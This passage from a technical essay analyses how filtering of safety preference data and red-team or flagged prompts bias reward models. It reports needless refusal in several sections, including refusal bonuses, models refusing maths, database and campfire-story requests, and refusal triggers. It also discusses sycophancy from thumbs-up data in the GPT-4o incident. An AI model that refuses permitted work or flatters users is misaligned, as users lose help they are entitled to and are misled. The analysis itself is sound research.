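If the developer discards every pair that the compliant response won, s_C is zero and ln k is infinite. McFadden's setting rules this out by requiring that each alternative in the reduced set would have had some chance of leading to that set if chosen (Dekker and Bansal, 2021, *A Bayesian perspective on sampling of alternatives*). Dekker and Bansal call this condition "rather trivial", which is true for housing surveys, but a safety dataset containing only pairs that the refusal won does not meet it.

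Butler and Whelan give the equivalent rule for sport, which Ford proved in 1957. Finite estimates exist only if the teams cannot be split into two groups where one group won every match between them. Refusals and answers are two such groups here, so the gap between them has no finite estimate.

The size of the gap then depends on how the developer trains the model. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) explains that when a model can separate the data perfectly, gradient descent makes its parameters grow without limit. If the model's only adjustable number is the gap between refusals and answers, and the gap starts at zero, it reaches about 2.2 at training time 10, 4.6 at time 100 and 6.9 at time 1,000, where training time is the step size multiplied by the number of steps. A penalty on large values stops the growth. Adding λ/2 times the squared gap to the average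 loss gives a final gap of 1.6 for λ = 0.1, 3.4 for λ = 0.01 and 5.2 for λ = 0.001.

None of these numbers depends on the judges' real preferences, so they would be the same whether the answer had won 80% or 8% of the original comparisons.

Stopping early and penalising large values have similar effects. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, compared the two for smooth convex problems, including logistic regression. With matched settings, the ratio of the two solutions' sizes is between 0.585 and 3.415, and their directions differ by at most 45 degrees. They also proved that early stopping, with a well-chosen stopping time, can give calibrated probabilities where training to convergence does not. However, this does not correct one-sided selection, because the probabilities approach those of the distribution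 that produced the training data, in which refusals always win.

Early stopping is common. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which reward models got worse on test data after a single pass through the training set. According to *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024), the drift penalty in DPO can slow the approach to an extreme solution but does not change where training ends up.

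Most preference data are one-sided at the level of the single prompt, because many prompts appear only once. Zhu and colleagues illustrate the problem with scoring such cases in isolation, using three options with true scores of 1, 0 and 0. They compare the best option with the second 1,000 times but with the third only once. The third option has a 0.27 probability of winning that single comparison, and if it wins, maximum likelihood scores it infinitely far above the best one.

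Real reward models avoid this mainly by sharing parameters across similar prompts. The 20% and 55.6% in the running example are therefore rates over a group of prompts that the model treats alike. Sharing also lets compliant wins on ordinary prompts limit the bonus on borderline ones, but only to the extent that the model treats the two groups as similar.

### What Bradley-Terry training recovers

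The derivation of the refusal bonus assumed that the judges' preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, avoid that assumption by starting from the dataset. They treat each entry as a draw from a distribution P over a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. From P they define the conditional preference distribution:

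ω(A beats B | x) = P(x, A, B) / [P(x, A, B) + P(x, B, A)]

P(x, A, B) is the probability that an entry has prompt x, with A chosen and B rejected. So ω is the share of comparisons between A and B that A won in the current data. For refusals in the running example, ω is 0.2 before selection and 0.556 after.

A reward model can reproduce ω exactly only if each response can be assigned a positive number h(x, y) such that the odds P(x, A, B) / P(x, B, A) equal h(x, A) / h(x, B) for every pair that appears. The reward is then the logarithm of h. The filter that treated polite and curt refusals differently broke this condition.

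Pukdee and colleagues identify one way of building a dataset that always satisfies it. If the developer draws the chosen response from one distribution, p₊, and independently draws the rejected response from another, p₋, the reward is

r(x, y) = ln [p₊(y | x) / p₋(y | x)]

A response scores highly if it appears more often among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones. This gives a second way to arrive at the refusal bonus. Suppose refusals make up a third of the chosen responses and two thirds of the rejected ones. Refusals then score ln(1/2), or −0.69, and answers score ln 2, or 0.69, so the gap between them is again −1.39.

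If a filter keeps all entries with a chosen refusal and a fifth of the rest, refusals rise to five sevenths of the chosen responses but remain two thirds of the rejected ones. Refusals then score 0.07 and answers −0.15, a gap of +0.22 in favor of refusals. The filter changes no labels, but it changes the reward by changing the mix of chosen responses.

NVIDIA's safety pairs for Nemotron 3 Nano come close to this design because the company draws the chosen and rejected responses at random from separate lists. Refusals of harmful prompts appear only on the chosen list, so their log ratio is infinite, while needless refusals of safe prompts appear only on the rejected list, which makes their log ratio minus infinity. If a Bradley-Terry model were trained on these pairs, the lists would determine the direction of both reward gaps, and the training settings would determine their size.

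The two responses in a pair are not always independent. Pukdee and colleagues give the example of a chosen response made by editing the rejected one, and warn that the Bradley-Terry model may then be the wrong model for the data.

### Why selecting prompts is different

The central theorem of Pukdee and colleagues rewrites the training loss. They group all entries that compare the same two responses to the same prompt. Within a group, A wins a share ω of the comparisons, and the reward model predicts a share q = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)). The group's average loss is −ω ln q − (1 − ω) ln(1 − q), which splits into a part that doesn't depend on the model and a Kullback-Leibler divergence:

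D(ω ‖ q) = ω ln(ω / q) + (1 − ω) ln((1 − ω) / (1 − q))

The divergence is zero if q equals ω and positive otherwise. Across the whole dataset,

average loss = constant + Σ w(x, {A, B}) · D(ω ‖ q)

The weight w is the share of entries that compare A with B on prompt x, regardless of which won. It is proportional to P(x, A, B) + P(x, B, A). In the loss, ω is the target for each comparison and w sets how much that comparison counts.

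The difference between prompt selection and outcome-dependent selection follows from these two formulas. Suppose the developer keeps each entry with a probability s(x) that depends only on the prompt. Selection then multiplies both P(x, A, B) and P(x, B, A) by s(x). This factor cancels from the numerator and denominator of ω, so the target stays the same. It does not cancel in w, so prompts the developer favours count for more. The same argument applies when the developer chooses which responses to compare before anyone judges them.

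Suppose instead that the developer keeps refusal wins with probability s_R and compliant wins with probability s_C. The two terms now have different factors, and the target for the refusal becomes

ω′ = kω / (kω + 1 − ω)

With ω = 0.2 and k = 5, this is 1 / 1.8, or 0.556. Outcome-dependent selection changes the target and usually the weights.

Pukdee and colleagues prove that if some set of scores reproduces the target ω, minimising the loss recovers ω for essentially every comparison that has positive weight. A sufficiently flexible reward model with enough data therefore still learns the judges' preferences on the prompts that remain after prompt selection, but after outcome-dependent selection it learns ω′ instead. In the running example, the true reward has an excess loss of 0.31 per mixed pair, so training moves away from it. More data from the same filter only makes the model's estimate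 of the wrong gap more precise.

Prompt selection has its own drawback, a loss of precision. The theorem does not cover prompts that the developer never samples, and with limited data the weights affect how quickly the model learns. Pukdee and colleagues measure this with "connectivity", which is roughly how well the training comparisons cover the differences between responses that matter in testing. They trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested all of them on general instructions. PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, had the lowest connectivity, and the model trained on it ranked 74.8% of test pairs correctly. A model trained on SHP, which had the highest connectivity, reached 78.4%, and one trained on pairs from the same source as the test reached 82.2%. The datasets also differ in who labelled them and how, so coverage may not explain the whole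 gap.

### When the weights matter after all

If no set of scores can reproduce the target, the reward model must accept errors on some comparisons to reduce errors on others, and the weight on each comparison determines the balance. Suppose a reward model does not distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones that sound alike, so it applies a single refusal gap to both. Judges prefer refusing on 90% of the harmful requests and 5% of the harmless ones. With equal numbers of each, refusals win 47.5% of comparisons, and the fitted gap is −0.10. If the developer makes nine prompts in ten harmful, refusals win 81.5% and the gap rises to 1.48. The reward model now scores refusing above complying on harmless requests too, even though no comparison was dropped because of its verdict.

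*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves a general version of this. If the Bradley-Terry model cannot capture a set of preferences exactly, then for any distribution used to sample responses, another distribution over the same responses gives a different best-fitting reward. More data does not solve the problem. In a simulation by Pukdee and colleagues with preferences that violated the model, the average error in predicted preference probabilities was still 6.6 percentage points after 131,072 comparisons, compared with 2.8 points when the preferences followed the model.

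Misspecification also weakens the link between mixed pairs and the learned reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs a case with four responses in two groups. On average, the log-odds in mixed pairs favour one group by 0.316, yet the best-fitting Bradley-Terry reward gives that group the lower mean score. The case shows that such a reversal is possible, not that it is common. So even a developer who knows the selection ratio, and can calculate exactly how far selection shifted the log-odds in mixed pairs, needs to test the trained reward model to find out how much the shift changed its scores.

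## Red-team prompts and flagged failures

Safety data often comes from red-team prompts and from responses that a reviewer or user has reported as bad. Using red-team prompts is often a form of prompt selection, which leaves the targets of a flexible reward model unchanged. Reported failures look similar but are usually selected by outcome, since a response enters the dataset because someone judged it bad.

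### Where red-team data leave a reward model guessing

Suppose a reward model's only input is how alarming a prompt's wording is, on a scale from 0 to 3, and it fits the refusal's score minus the answer's score as a linear function of that level. The judges' true gaps at levels 0 to 3 are −4, −3, 1 and 2. They want answers to ordinary prompts (level 0) and to harmless prompts that sound alarming (level 1), and they usually want refusals at levels 2 and 3. The table shows how often a refusal should win at each level, and what the model predicts if its training prompts all come from one end of the scale.

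| Wording | True share won by refusals | Trained on levels 2 and 3 | Trained on levels 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | 2% | 27% | 2% |
| Level 1 | 5% | 50% | 5% |
| Level 2 | 73% | 73% | 12% |
| Level 3 | 88% | 88% | 27% |

Nobody filtered the judges' verdicts here, and the model trained on red-team prompts (levels 2 and 3) matches the judges' preferences exactly at those levels. But at level 1, where judges prefer an answer 20 times as often as a refusal, it scores the two equally. A model trained on ordinary prompts makes the opposite error and answers prompts it should refuse. Adding a few prompts from the other end of the range would move the fitted line only slightly, because they would carry little weight in the loss.

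A reward model with a separate number for each level would avoid the problem wherever it had data. Real reward models fall between this and the straight line, so researchers have to measure the distortion. The most careful measurements come from reading tasks, where each question has one right answer, rather than from reward models.

### Trying to fool a model and succeeding

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, distinguished questions written to fool a model from questions that did fool it. They randomly assigned crowdworkers to write questions about short Wikipedia passages, either freely or against a model, with a bonus of 15 cents for each question the model got wrong. Each worker wrote five questions per passage. If two of the five fooled the model, for example, the researchers put those two in one training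 set, two randomly chosen questions written against the model in another, and two freely written questions in a third. The three sets therefore cover the same passages and are the same size, with about 11,300 questions each when workers wrote against the model BERT.

The researchers then trained three models on each set and tested them on 12 outside datasets. These are the average shares of exactly correct answers:

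| Trained model | Ordinary questions | Attempts to fool BERT | Successful attempts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 33.2% | 30.2% | 23.4% |
| RoBERTa | 43.9% | 42.6% | 38.0% |
| ELECTRA | 35.9% | 34.5% | 29.5% |

Training on adversarially written questions lowered accuracy a little, and keeping only the questions that fooled the model lowered it considerably more. Models trained on a random sample of all attempts scored higher than models trained only on successful ones in all 36 combinations of model and test. Even on adversarial tests, training on successes was barely better than training on attempts. On a separate set of questions that other workers had written to fool RoBERTa, a RoBERTa model scored 21.9% after training on successes, 21.3% after training on attempts and 12.8% after training on ordinary questions.

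One likely reason is the mix of questions. BERT seems to have been good at dates, so few questions about dates fooled it. Among the 1,130 held-out questions of each kind, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 103 of the attempts to fool BERT and 50 of the successful attempts. Wrong answer keys may also have contributed, since a model that answered such a question correctly would be counted as fooled. The researchers had other workers check about a fifth of the questions, but they did not measure how much of the gap came from these errors.

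Adversarial examples can also train a better model than ordinary ones. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) collected 20 rounds of examples for a task in which a model decides whether a sentence follows from a passage. In one condition, workers tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Ordinary examples gave the best results for the first four rounds. But by the end, on a test that experts had written without using a model, the model trained on adversarial examples made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary examples.

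Unlike the successes-only set, this design kept every example that passed a label check, whether or not the example fooled the model. Writers earned a bonus for fooling the model. The study also used only ten passages, so thousands of examples could cover them densely, and the choice of prompts should matter least when coverage is dense. A safety team writing red-team prompts about an open-ended world can't count on such coverage.

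### Flags and labelling errors

Suppose that 5% of a model's responses are bad, meaning that judges would have preferred a refusal. Reviewers flag 90% of the bad responses and 5% of the good ones. Out of 10,000 responses, they flag 450 of the 500 bad ones and 475 of the 9,500 good ones, so only 49% of the flagged responses are bad.

This is choice-based sampling again. Reviewers flag bad responses at 18 times the rate of good ones, so the odds of a bad response are 18 to 19 among flagged items, compared with true odds of 1 to 19. The effect on the reward model depends on how the developer uses the 925 flagged items.

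If someone writes a refusal for every flagged item and marks it as preferred, 475 of the labels are wrong. If a second reviewer corrects those labels and keeps the pairs, all the labels are right, but refusals win 49% of the pairs instead of 5%, which gives a refusal bonus of ln 18, or 2.89. Throwing out the 475 mistaken flags instead makes the selection worse. The 450 remaining labels are also right, but a refusal wins every pair, so the data put no upper limit on the reward for refusing.

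Researchers who collect model failures know that some apparent failures come from wrong labels. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) reports two error rates for the model that the example writers tried to fool. The unverified rate counts every disagreement between the model and the writer, and the verified rate counts only those where other annotators confirmed the writer's label. Wallace and colleagues' label check removed 30% of the ordinary examples and 37% of those that workers wrote to fool the retrained model, which gives a rough idea of the difference in quality.

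A developer can avoid the second problem by keeping only the flagged prompt, sampling new responses to it, and asking judges who don't know about the flag to compare them. The flag then determines which prompt is used but doesn't influence the new verdict. Even so, flagged prompts may deserve refusals more often than similar prompts that nobody flagged. If the reward model can't distinguish the two groups, it will apply the harsher verdicts to both.

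Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, ran a similar experiment but collected new answers instead of new comparisons. From logs of real conversations, they took one set of prompts where the user's next message complained about the first answer, and a random set for comparison. GPT-4o-mini wrote new answers to both sets without seeing the complaints, and they trained two small models on the results. On WildBench, a test made from real user requests, training on the complaint prompts led to lower scores than training on the random ones in all four comparisons, but only one difference was large (51.7 against 56.2). On MT-Bench, a set of shorter questions, the complaint prompts helped one model and hurt the other.

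So collecting prompts that had caused trouble brought no reliable gain, and mostly did little harm. But the two sets were probably less distinct than intended, because GPT-4o-mini also decided which messages were complaints, and it matched human annotators on only 55% of messages when sorting them into praise, complaint or neither.

### What thumbs-up and thumbs-down measure

Most users never rate an answer, and those who do are not representative. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, cite a deployed system in which 34% of ratings were positive, while an estimate corrected for selection put the share of satisfactory answers at 83%. If only satisfaction affected who responded, unhappy users would have to be about 9.5 times as likely as happy ones to leave a rating. That ratio is rough because the 83% comes from a statistical model.

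They then tested their correction on a public dataset, treating GPT-4's scores as the truth and simulating users who rated selectively. The plain average of the ratings was off by 25 to 43 percentage points. A correction that used outside knowledge of how often users leave each kind of rating reduced the error to between 4 and 13 points. Without that knowledge, the error was still 22 to 33 points, because many combinations of quality and response rates fit the ratings equally well. For the same reason, no one can recover a logit intercept from a selected sample alone.

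Ratings also depend on more than the quality of the answer. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes models that Meta trained to predict user reactions in its social chat apps. Users often skipped the thumbs-up on a clarifying question and gave it to the final answer, so the models favoured long answers over questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and goodbyes are common. The models relied too heavily on how happy the user had seemed earlier in the conversation.

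Nie and colleagues also found a fourth bias, which is that the ratio of positive to negative ratings differed greatly between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. A model could therefore predict ratings well by recognising the use, but this doesn't help it choose between two answers to the same prompt. Meta ended up using predicted ratings only as an extra score when picking training examples, not as a direct reward.

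Meta's team also found a problem with a standard method of selecting hard prompts, which takes those where the model's answers get the lowest average reward. The method over-represented role-play and romantic prompts fourfold, because longer conversations got lower scores whatever their quality. Since Bradley-Terry scores are comparable only between answers to the same prompt, the team switched to selecting prompts whose answers varied most in score.

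The best-known failure of user feedback is the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which OpenAI withdrew within days because the model had become too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update had done well in offline tests and in a trial with a small group of users, but such trials also count thumbs-up ratings, so they could easily share the bias. Some expert testers had felt that something was off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway.

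This case is weaker evidence about selection than its fame suggests. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, changed several things at once and published no measurement of the separate effect of the thumbs data. Its account also doesn't separate which users chose to respond from what those users liked. Flattery might still have been rated highest if every user had rated every answer. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) also suggests that users may prefer such answers. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual in conversations with Claude that could have weakened their own judgement, for example by confirming a false belief. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proves that training can strengthen such a preference when agreeable answers are over-represented among those with high rewards.

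User feedback probably doesn't push a model towards refusing. Liu and colleagues found that prompts followed by praise were slightly more toxic than random ones, and they saw users praising the model for answering requests it should have declined. Refusals made up less than 3% of responses in every group, and were about as common before complaints as before praise. Flags from safety reviewers and thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users may therefore produce opposite biases.

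Some evidence also supports using feedback more. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) compared revised answers that a model wrote with and without access to the user's feedback. Revisions that used the feedback fixed the problem significantly more often, but AI judges frequently preferred the ones that hadn't fixed it. Liu and colleagues relied on AI judges and a reward model, so they may have underestimated how much feedback can help. However, complaints can be useless for estimating how often answers are wrong, even when they are excellent guides to what is wrong with a particular answer.

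### Harmless remnants of harmful prompts

A dataset of harmful prompts, each paired with a refusal, is the limiting case of both practices, because all the prompts come from one end of the range and the compliant answer never wins. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, studied what a language model learns from such data. They trained the policy without a reward model, so the formula for the refusal bonus doesn't apply to their results.

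Their idea is that a harmful prompt consists mostly of harmless material. A request for help with making a fake testimonial video contains "Can you help me" and the making of a video, and training attaches the refusal to these parts as well as to the fraud. Xue and colleagues call such harmless cues refusal triggers. (A rival account traces over-refusal to pretraining instead.)

To isolate the triggers, they asked GPT-4o to list the harmless events in each harmful training prompt, then to rewrite the prompt with as few changes as possible so that only those events remained. A request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one about accessing the cabinet and retrieving documents "legally and securely". They then gave GPT-4o the rewritten prompt as an ordinary request. If it declined, they repeated the extraction.

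GPT-4o also produced paraphrases at three levels of distance from the trigger. Level 1 paraphrases keep every element of the trigger in different words, level 2 paraphrases may drop one element, and level 3 paraphrases may drop any number. In the example, the level 3 paraphrase is only a question about how to obtain documents safely from an office.

The main experiment used a version of Llama 3 from which someone had removed the safety training. Xue and colleagues fine-tuned it with the loss

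loss = α · (loss on refusals of harmful prompts) + (1 − α) · (loss on answers to harmless prompts)

The model trains only on refusals when α = 1, and most of the weight is on harmless prompts when α = 0.2. The table shows the share of prompts the model refused.

| Test prompts | Before training | Harmful data only (α = 1) | Harmless data mixed in (α = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggers | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
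| Level 1 | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| Level 2 | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Level 3 | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

The column for α = 1 is weak evidence about triggers, because a model that refused everything would produce nearly the same numbers. The last column is better evidence, because the model still refused 71% of the triggers with harmless data in the mix, and it refused less often as the wording moved away from the harmful prompts.

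Xue and colleagues also compared the internal states of a fine-tuned Llama 2 as it processed harmless prompts from the Koala collection. On average, the prompts it refused were closer to the triggers than those it answered. This fits their explanation, but a correlation can't show that the similarity caused the refusals.

### Matched controls for harmful prompts

To address this cause, Xue and colleagues used 248 harmless prompts made from the triggers, each with a helpful answer, instead of about 22,000 generic instructions from the public Alpaca dataset. The results for the Llama 3 model were as follows.

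| Test | Before training | With generic prompts | With matched prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koala, refused | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| Harmless half of JailbreakBench, refused | 10% | 96% | 56% |
| Grade-school mathematics, refused | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Database queries, refused | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| Hard OR-Bench prompts, refused | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Harmful SorryBench prompts, answered | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

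Epidemiologists use a similar design. They pair each patient with a matched control, a healthy person of the same age, sex or neighbourhood, so that these traits aren't mistaken for causes of the disease. Generic prompts are more like the random Americans in the liver cancer study. They differ from the harmful prompts in topic and phrasing as well as harm, and a model can learn to refuse based on any of these differences. A matched prompt has the same topic and phrasing as the harmful one, so harm is the main remaining difference.

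This may also explain the 95.8% refusal rate on mathematics. Arithmetic problems share few cues with harmful requests, so triggers alone can hardly account for it. Perhaps the model had learned to answer prompts that looked like Alpaca's and refuse the rest. The matched prompts would have made that rule useless, but Xue and colleagues did not test this.

Their tables don't support their claim that the method brings refusals below the level of the untuned model. Across four combinations of model and training method and five tests of harmless prompts, refusals rose after training in 16 of the 20 cases, stayed equal in two and fell in two. The trained models still refused 52% to 59% of the hard OR-Bench prompts. The summary averages are also unreliable, because the same untuned Llama 3, with the same individual scores, averages 89.95 in one table and 70.72 in another.

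The untuned Llama 3 is a harsh standard, however, because it answered at least 80% of the harmful prompts. The matched prompts gave fewer refusals than generic ones in 19 of 20 cases and tied in the other. They also weakened the defence in all 12 comparisons on harmful prompts. The loss was 1 to 7 percentage points with supervised training but reached 17 points on SorryBench with reinforcement learning, which is more than slight. Xue and colleagues counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", so a refusal worded differently would have counted as an answer.

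The harmless prompts have to match the harmful ones closely. When Xue and colleagues built the harmless training set from level 2 paraphrases, the refusal rate on Koala was 54.6%, hardly better than the 57.2% with generic prompts. With level 3 paraphrases it was 60.3%. GPT-4o produced these sets from the harmful prompts, as it did the closely matched ones, so neither source nor general style can explain why the closer matches worked. But it is surprising that dropping a single element undid almost all of the benefit, and with one figure per condition and no repeated runs, some of the difference could be chance.

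## Refusal wording and length as stand-ins for safety

The refusal triggers that Xue and colleagues studied are parts of prompts, but responses contain cues too. Refusals tend to be shorter than answers, and many begin with an apology or a stock phrase such as "I cannot help with that". If refusals win most of the mixed pairs in a dataset, then shortness, apologies and declining all predict the winner, and a reward model can lower its loss by rewarding any of them.

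Shortness and apologies are spurious features, meaning that they predict the label in the training data but don't make a response good or safe. A reward model that relies on shortness can score a short wrong answer above a thorough correct one. If it relies on apologies, it will give lower scores to direct answers of any length.

### How a spurious feature gains weight

In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) worked out when DPO training gives weight to such a feature. They analysed a simple policy that scores a response as a weighted sum of its features. Since DPO uses the Bradley-Terry likelihood, the result also applies to a reward model with linear scores.

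Suppose there are only two features, quality, which matters to judges, and length, which doesn't. For each pair, let a be the quality of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and let b be the same difference in length. If the gaps between scores are small, training arrives at

weight on length ≈ 2 · (E[a²]·E[b] − E[ab]·E[a]) / (E[a²]·E[b²] − E[ab]²)

Here E[·] is the average over the training distribution. Length can gain weight through two channels. In mean bias, the chosen response is longer on average, so E[b] isn't zero. In correlation leakage, length varies with quality, so E[ab] isn't zero and some of the weight that should go to quality goes to length. Moya and colleagues prove that the weight on length is "generically" nonzero if either channel is present. More data from the same source doesn't help, because the formula contains only averages over that source.

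The word "generically" is needed because the two terms can cancel. In one important case, the judges' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and depend only on quality, so the weight on length is zero, however closely length tracks quality.

For example, suppose the two responses in each of 1,000 pairs differ by one unit in quality and one unit in length. The better response wins 60% of the time and is the longer one in 75% of pairs. Then E[a] is 0.2, E[b] is 0.1 and E[ab] is 0.5, so the numerator is 0.1 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.

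If the developer now discards half of the 450 pairs in which the shorter response won, the averages become 0.35, 0.42 and 0.55, and the weight on length rises to 0.64. The exact value is ln 2, or 0.69, by the same argument that gives the refusal bonus. Outcome-dependent selection can therefore create a spurious weight, as can judges who like long responses for their own sake.

### Training on ties

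Moya and colleagues propose adding ties to the training data. A tie is a pair of equally good responses that differ in a spurious feature, such as length, and a coin flip decides which one counts as chosen. Length can't predict a coin flip, so a model that relies on length makes confident errors on the ties, which raises its loss. In the formula, ties add to E[b²] without adding to E[b] or E[ab].

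If a quarter of the training pairs are ties, and length varies as much in the ties as in the other pairs, the weight on length must shrink by at least a quarter under the formula. In the example above, it falls from 0.64 to 0.44. Ties reduce a spurious weight but don't remove it unless every pair is a tie.

The experiments used synthetic data. In the most realistic one, a language model learned to choose between hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, while features such as building age and lobby size only correlated with quality in the training data. After ordinary DPO, the model chose correctly 92% of the time when these correlations still held, 74% when they were absent and 64% when they were reversed. When the training data included ties, the figures were 92%, 83% and 87%. Moya and colleagues leave tests on natural preference data to future work.

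In a follow-up, *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) show that training on a tie doesn't change the model if it already gives both responses the same score. They therefore select the ties with the largest gap between the two scores, which takes only a forward pass through the model. These ties reduced reliance on spurious features about as much as a larger random set did.

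Ties are harder to use for refusals. A refusal and a compliant answer to the same prompt are rarely equally good, and treating them as a tie on a harmless prompt would teach the model that a needless refusal is acceptable. Two refusals of the same request make a better tie, such as a curt, apologetic one and a longer, plainly worded one. Such ties could make a reward model less sensitive to wording and length, but they can't remove a refusal bonus because they don't compare refusals with answers.

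### A length correction that changed the refusal data

The most detailed evidence from a real reward model comes from *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026), which tried to correct a different bias, a preference for long and heavily formatted responses. The researchers trained Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model with nine billion parameters, on 74,508 preference pairs with the usual Bradley-Terry loss. They then calculated a new weight for every pair and retrained the model from the start.

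The pairs came from a public dataset by the company Skywork. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) describe building its safety portion from WildGuardMix, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts with both refusals and compliant responses. They marked the refusal as chosen for harmful prompts and the compliant response as chosen for harmless ones. An early version of their reward model already did well on plainly worded prompts, so they used only adversarial ones, in which elaborate framing makes it hard to tell whether the request is harmful. They then kept only the pairs that a reward model ranked correctly.

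That last filter is outcome-dependent, because a pair survived only if its label agreed with the model's ranking. If the model tended to rank longer answers higher, for example, the filter would have removed more pairs in which the refusal won than pairs in which the compliant answer won. The final counts don't show which way the filter skewed the data.

The reweighting method of Wang and colleagues, called patterning, has three steps:

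1. Sample many slightly altered copies of the trained reward model that still fit the training data well.
2. For each training pair, measure how its loss varies across these copies together with the loss on a set of test comparisons. This covariance estimates how the test loss would change if the pair counted for more.
3. Solve for the weights that should make the model worse at test comparisons where the more elaborate response is right, and better at those where it is wrong.

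A weight of 1 leaves a pair unchanged, and a weight of 0.5 makes it count half as much. About 5% of the weights were negative. For these pairs, Wang and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected responses and used the absolute value of the weight.

As Wang and colleagues intended, the method raised accuracy from 42% to 57% on comparisons where the wrong response was the more elaborate one. Refusals were not part of the target, but the new weights affected them very unevenly. The refusal counts are approximate because Wang and colleagues identified refusals by searching for typical phrases.

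| Which response refuses | Pairs | Average weight |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 68,510 | 0.99 |
| Only the chosen one | 2,384 | 0.96 |
| Only the rejected one | 3,466 | 0.51 |
| Both | 148 | 0.88 |

Halving a pair's weight has the same average effect on the loss as keeping half of such pairs. The weights therefore amount to unplanned outcome-dependent selection, with a selection ratio of about 1.9 (0.96 divided by 0.51). Refusals won 41% of the mixed pairs before the reweighting and 56% afterwards, if each pair counts by its average weight. This calculation is rough because some individual weights were negative.

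The weights fell so far because the preferred full answer is usually longer than the rejected refusal. The following breakdown covers the 3,466 pairs in which only the rejected response refuses.

| Length of the chosen response | Pairs | Average weight | Share with a negative weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than twice the refusal | 2,112 | 0.27 | 27% |
| One to two times the refusal | 587 | 0.67 | 20% |
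| No longer than the refusal | 767 | 1.07 | 3% |

Of the 2,112 pairs in the first row, 1,955 come from the harmless prompts in WildGuardMix. In one of these pairs, the user asks for a passage of fiction in which two campers put out a fire without attracting attention. The chosen response contains the passage, and the rejected one is a refusal to describe how to smother a campfire.

Length doesn't seem to explain the whole drop in weight. Wang and colleagues compared these pairs with 10,153 others in which the chosen response was also more than twice as long but the rejected one wasn't a refusal. Those had an average weight of 0.56, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset, so length can account for about 60% of the fall to 0.27. Wang and colleagues attribute the rest to the refusals themselves. But the comparison is loose, because an answer can easily be ten times as long as a one-line refusal,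 while many of the other pairs may barely pass the threshold of two. Some of the remaining 40% could therefore also be due to length.

### Separating length from refusal

Measuring the effect on refusals requires test pairs in which length and refusal vary separately. *RewardBench* (2024), an early test for reward models, didn't provide them. Its safety portion includes 250 alarming but harmless prompts, each with a compliant response as the right choice and a full or partial refusal as the wrong one. A reward model that just scores longer responses higher could do well on these pairs.

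*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) added control over style. It has 157 harmless prompts that sound alarming, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game. For each, GPT-4o wrote a right response, which answers the question, and a wrong one, which is a refusal written under over-cautious instructions. Another 284 prompts are harmful, so refusal is the right response.

Every response comes in a concise version, a detailed version in plain text and a detailed version with formatting. The benchmark compares each version of the right response with each version of the wrong one, and sorts the comparisons into three splits. The right response is more elaborate in the easy split, both have the same style in the normal split, and the wrong response is more elaborate in the hard split. Wang and colleagues report these accuracies, averaged over five training runs.

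| Split | Harmless prompts, before | Harmless prompts, after | Harmful prompts, before | Harmful prompts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 96.3% | 52.2% | 99.1% | 92.8% |
| Normal | 92.2% | 75.4% | 98.6% | 99.4% |
| Hard | 74.9% | 89.1% | 96.9% | 99.8% |

A reweighted model that had learned only to favour refusals would have lost accuracy on harmless prompts in all three splits, because the refusal is always the wrong choice there. One that had learned only to penalise length would have lost accuracy on the easy split, where the answer is longer, gained accuracy on the hard split, where the refusal is longer, and changed little on the normal split. The rise from 75% to 89% on the hard split therefore suggests a length penalty, and the fall from 92% to 75% on the normal split suggests a reward for refusing.

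Both effects work against the answer on the easy split, so the fall from 96% to 52% overstates how much the model came to favour refusals. The normal split is the cleaner test because the two responses in each pair are about equally long. Across all the safety prompts, the right responses average 25, 172 and 385 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the three styles, and the wrong ones 29, 183 and 438. Accuracy on the normal split changed by no more than 2.2 percentage points in chat, code and mathematics, so the drop wasn't a general loss of ability.

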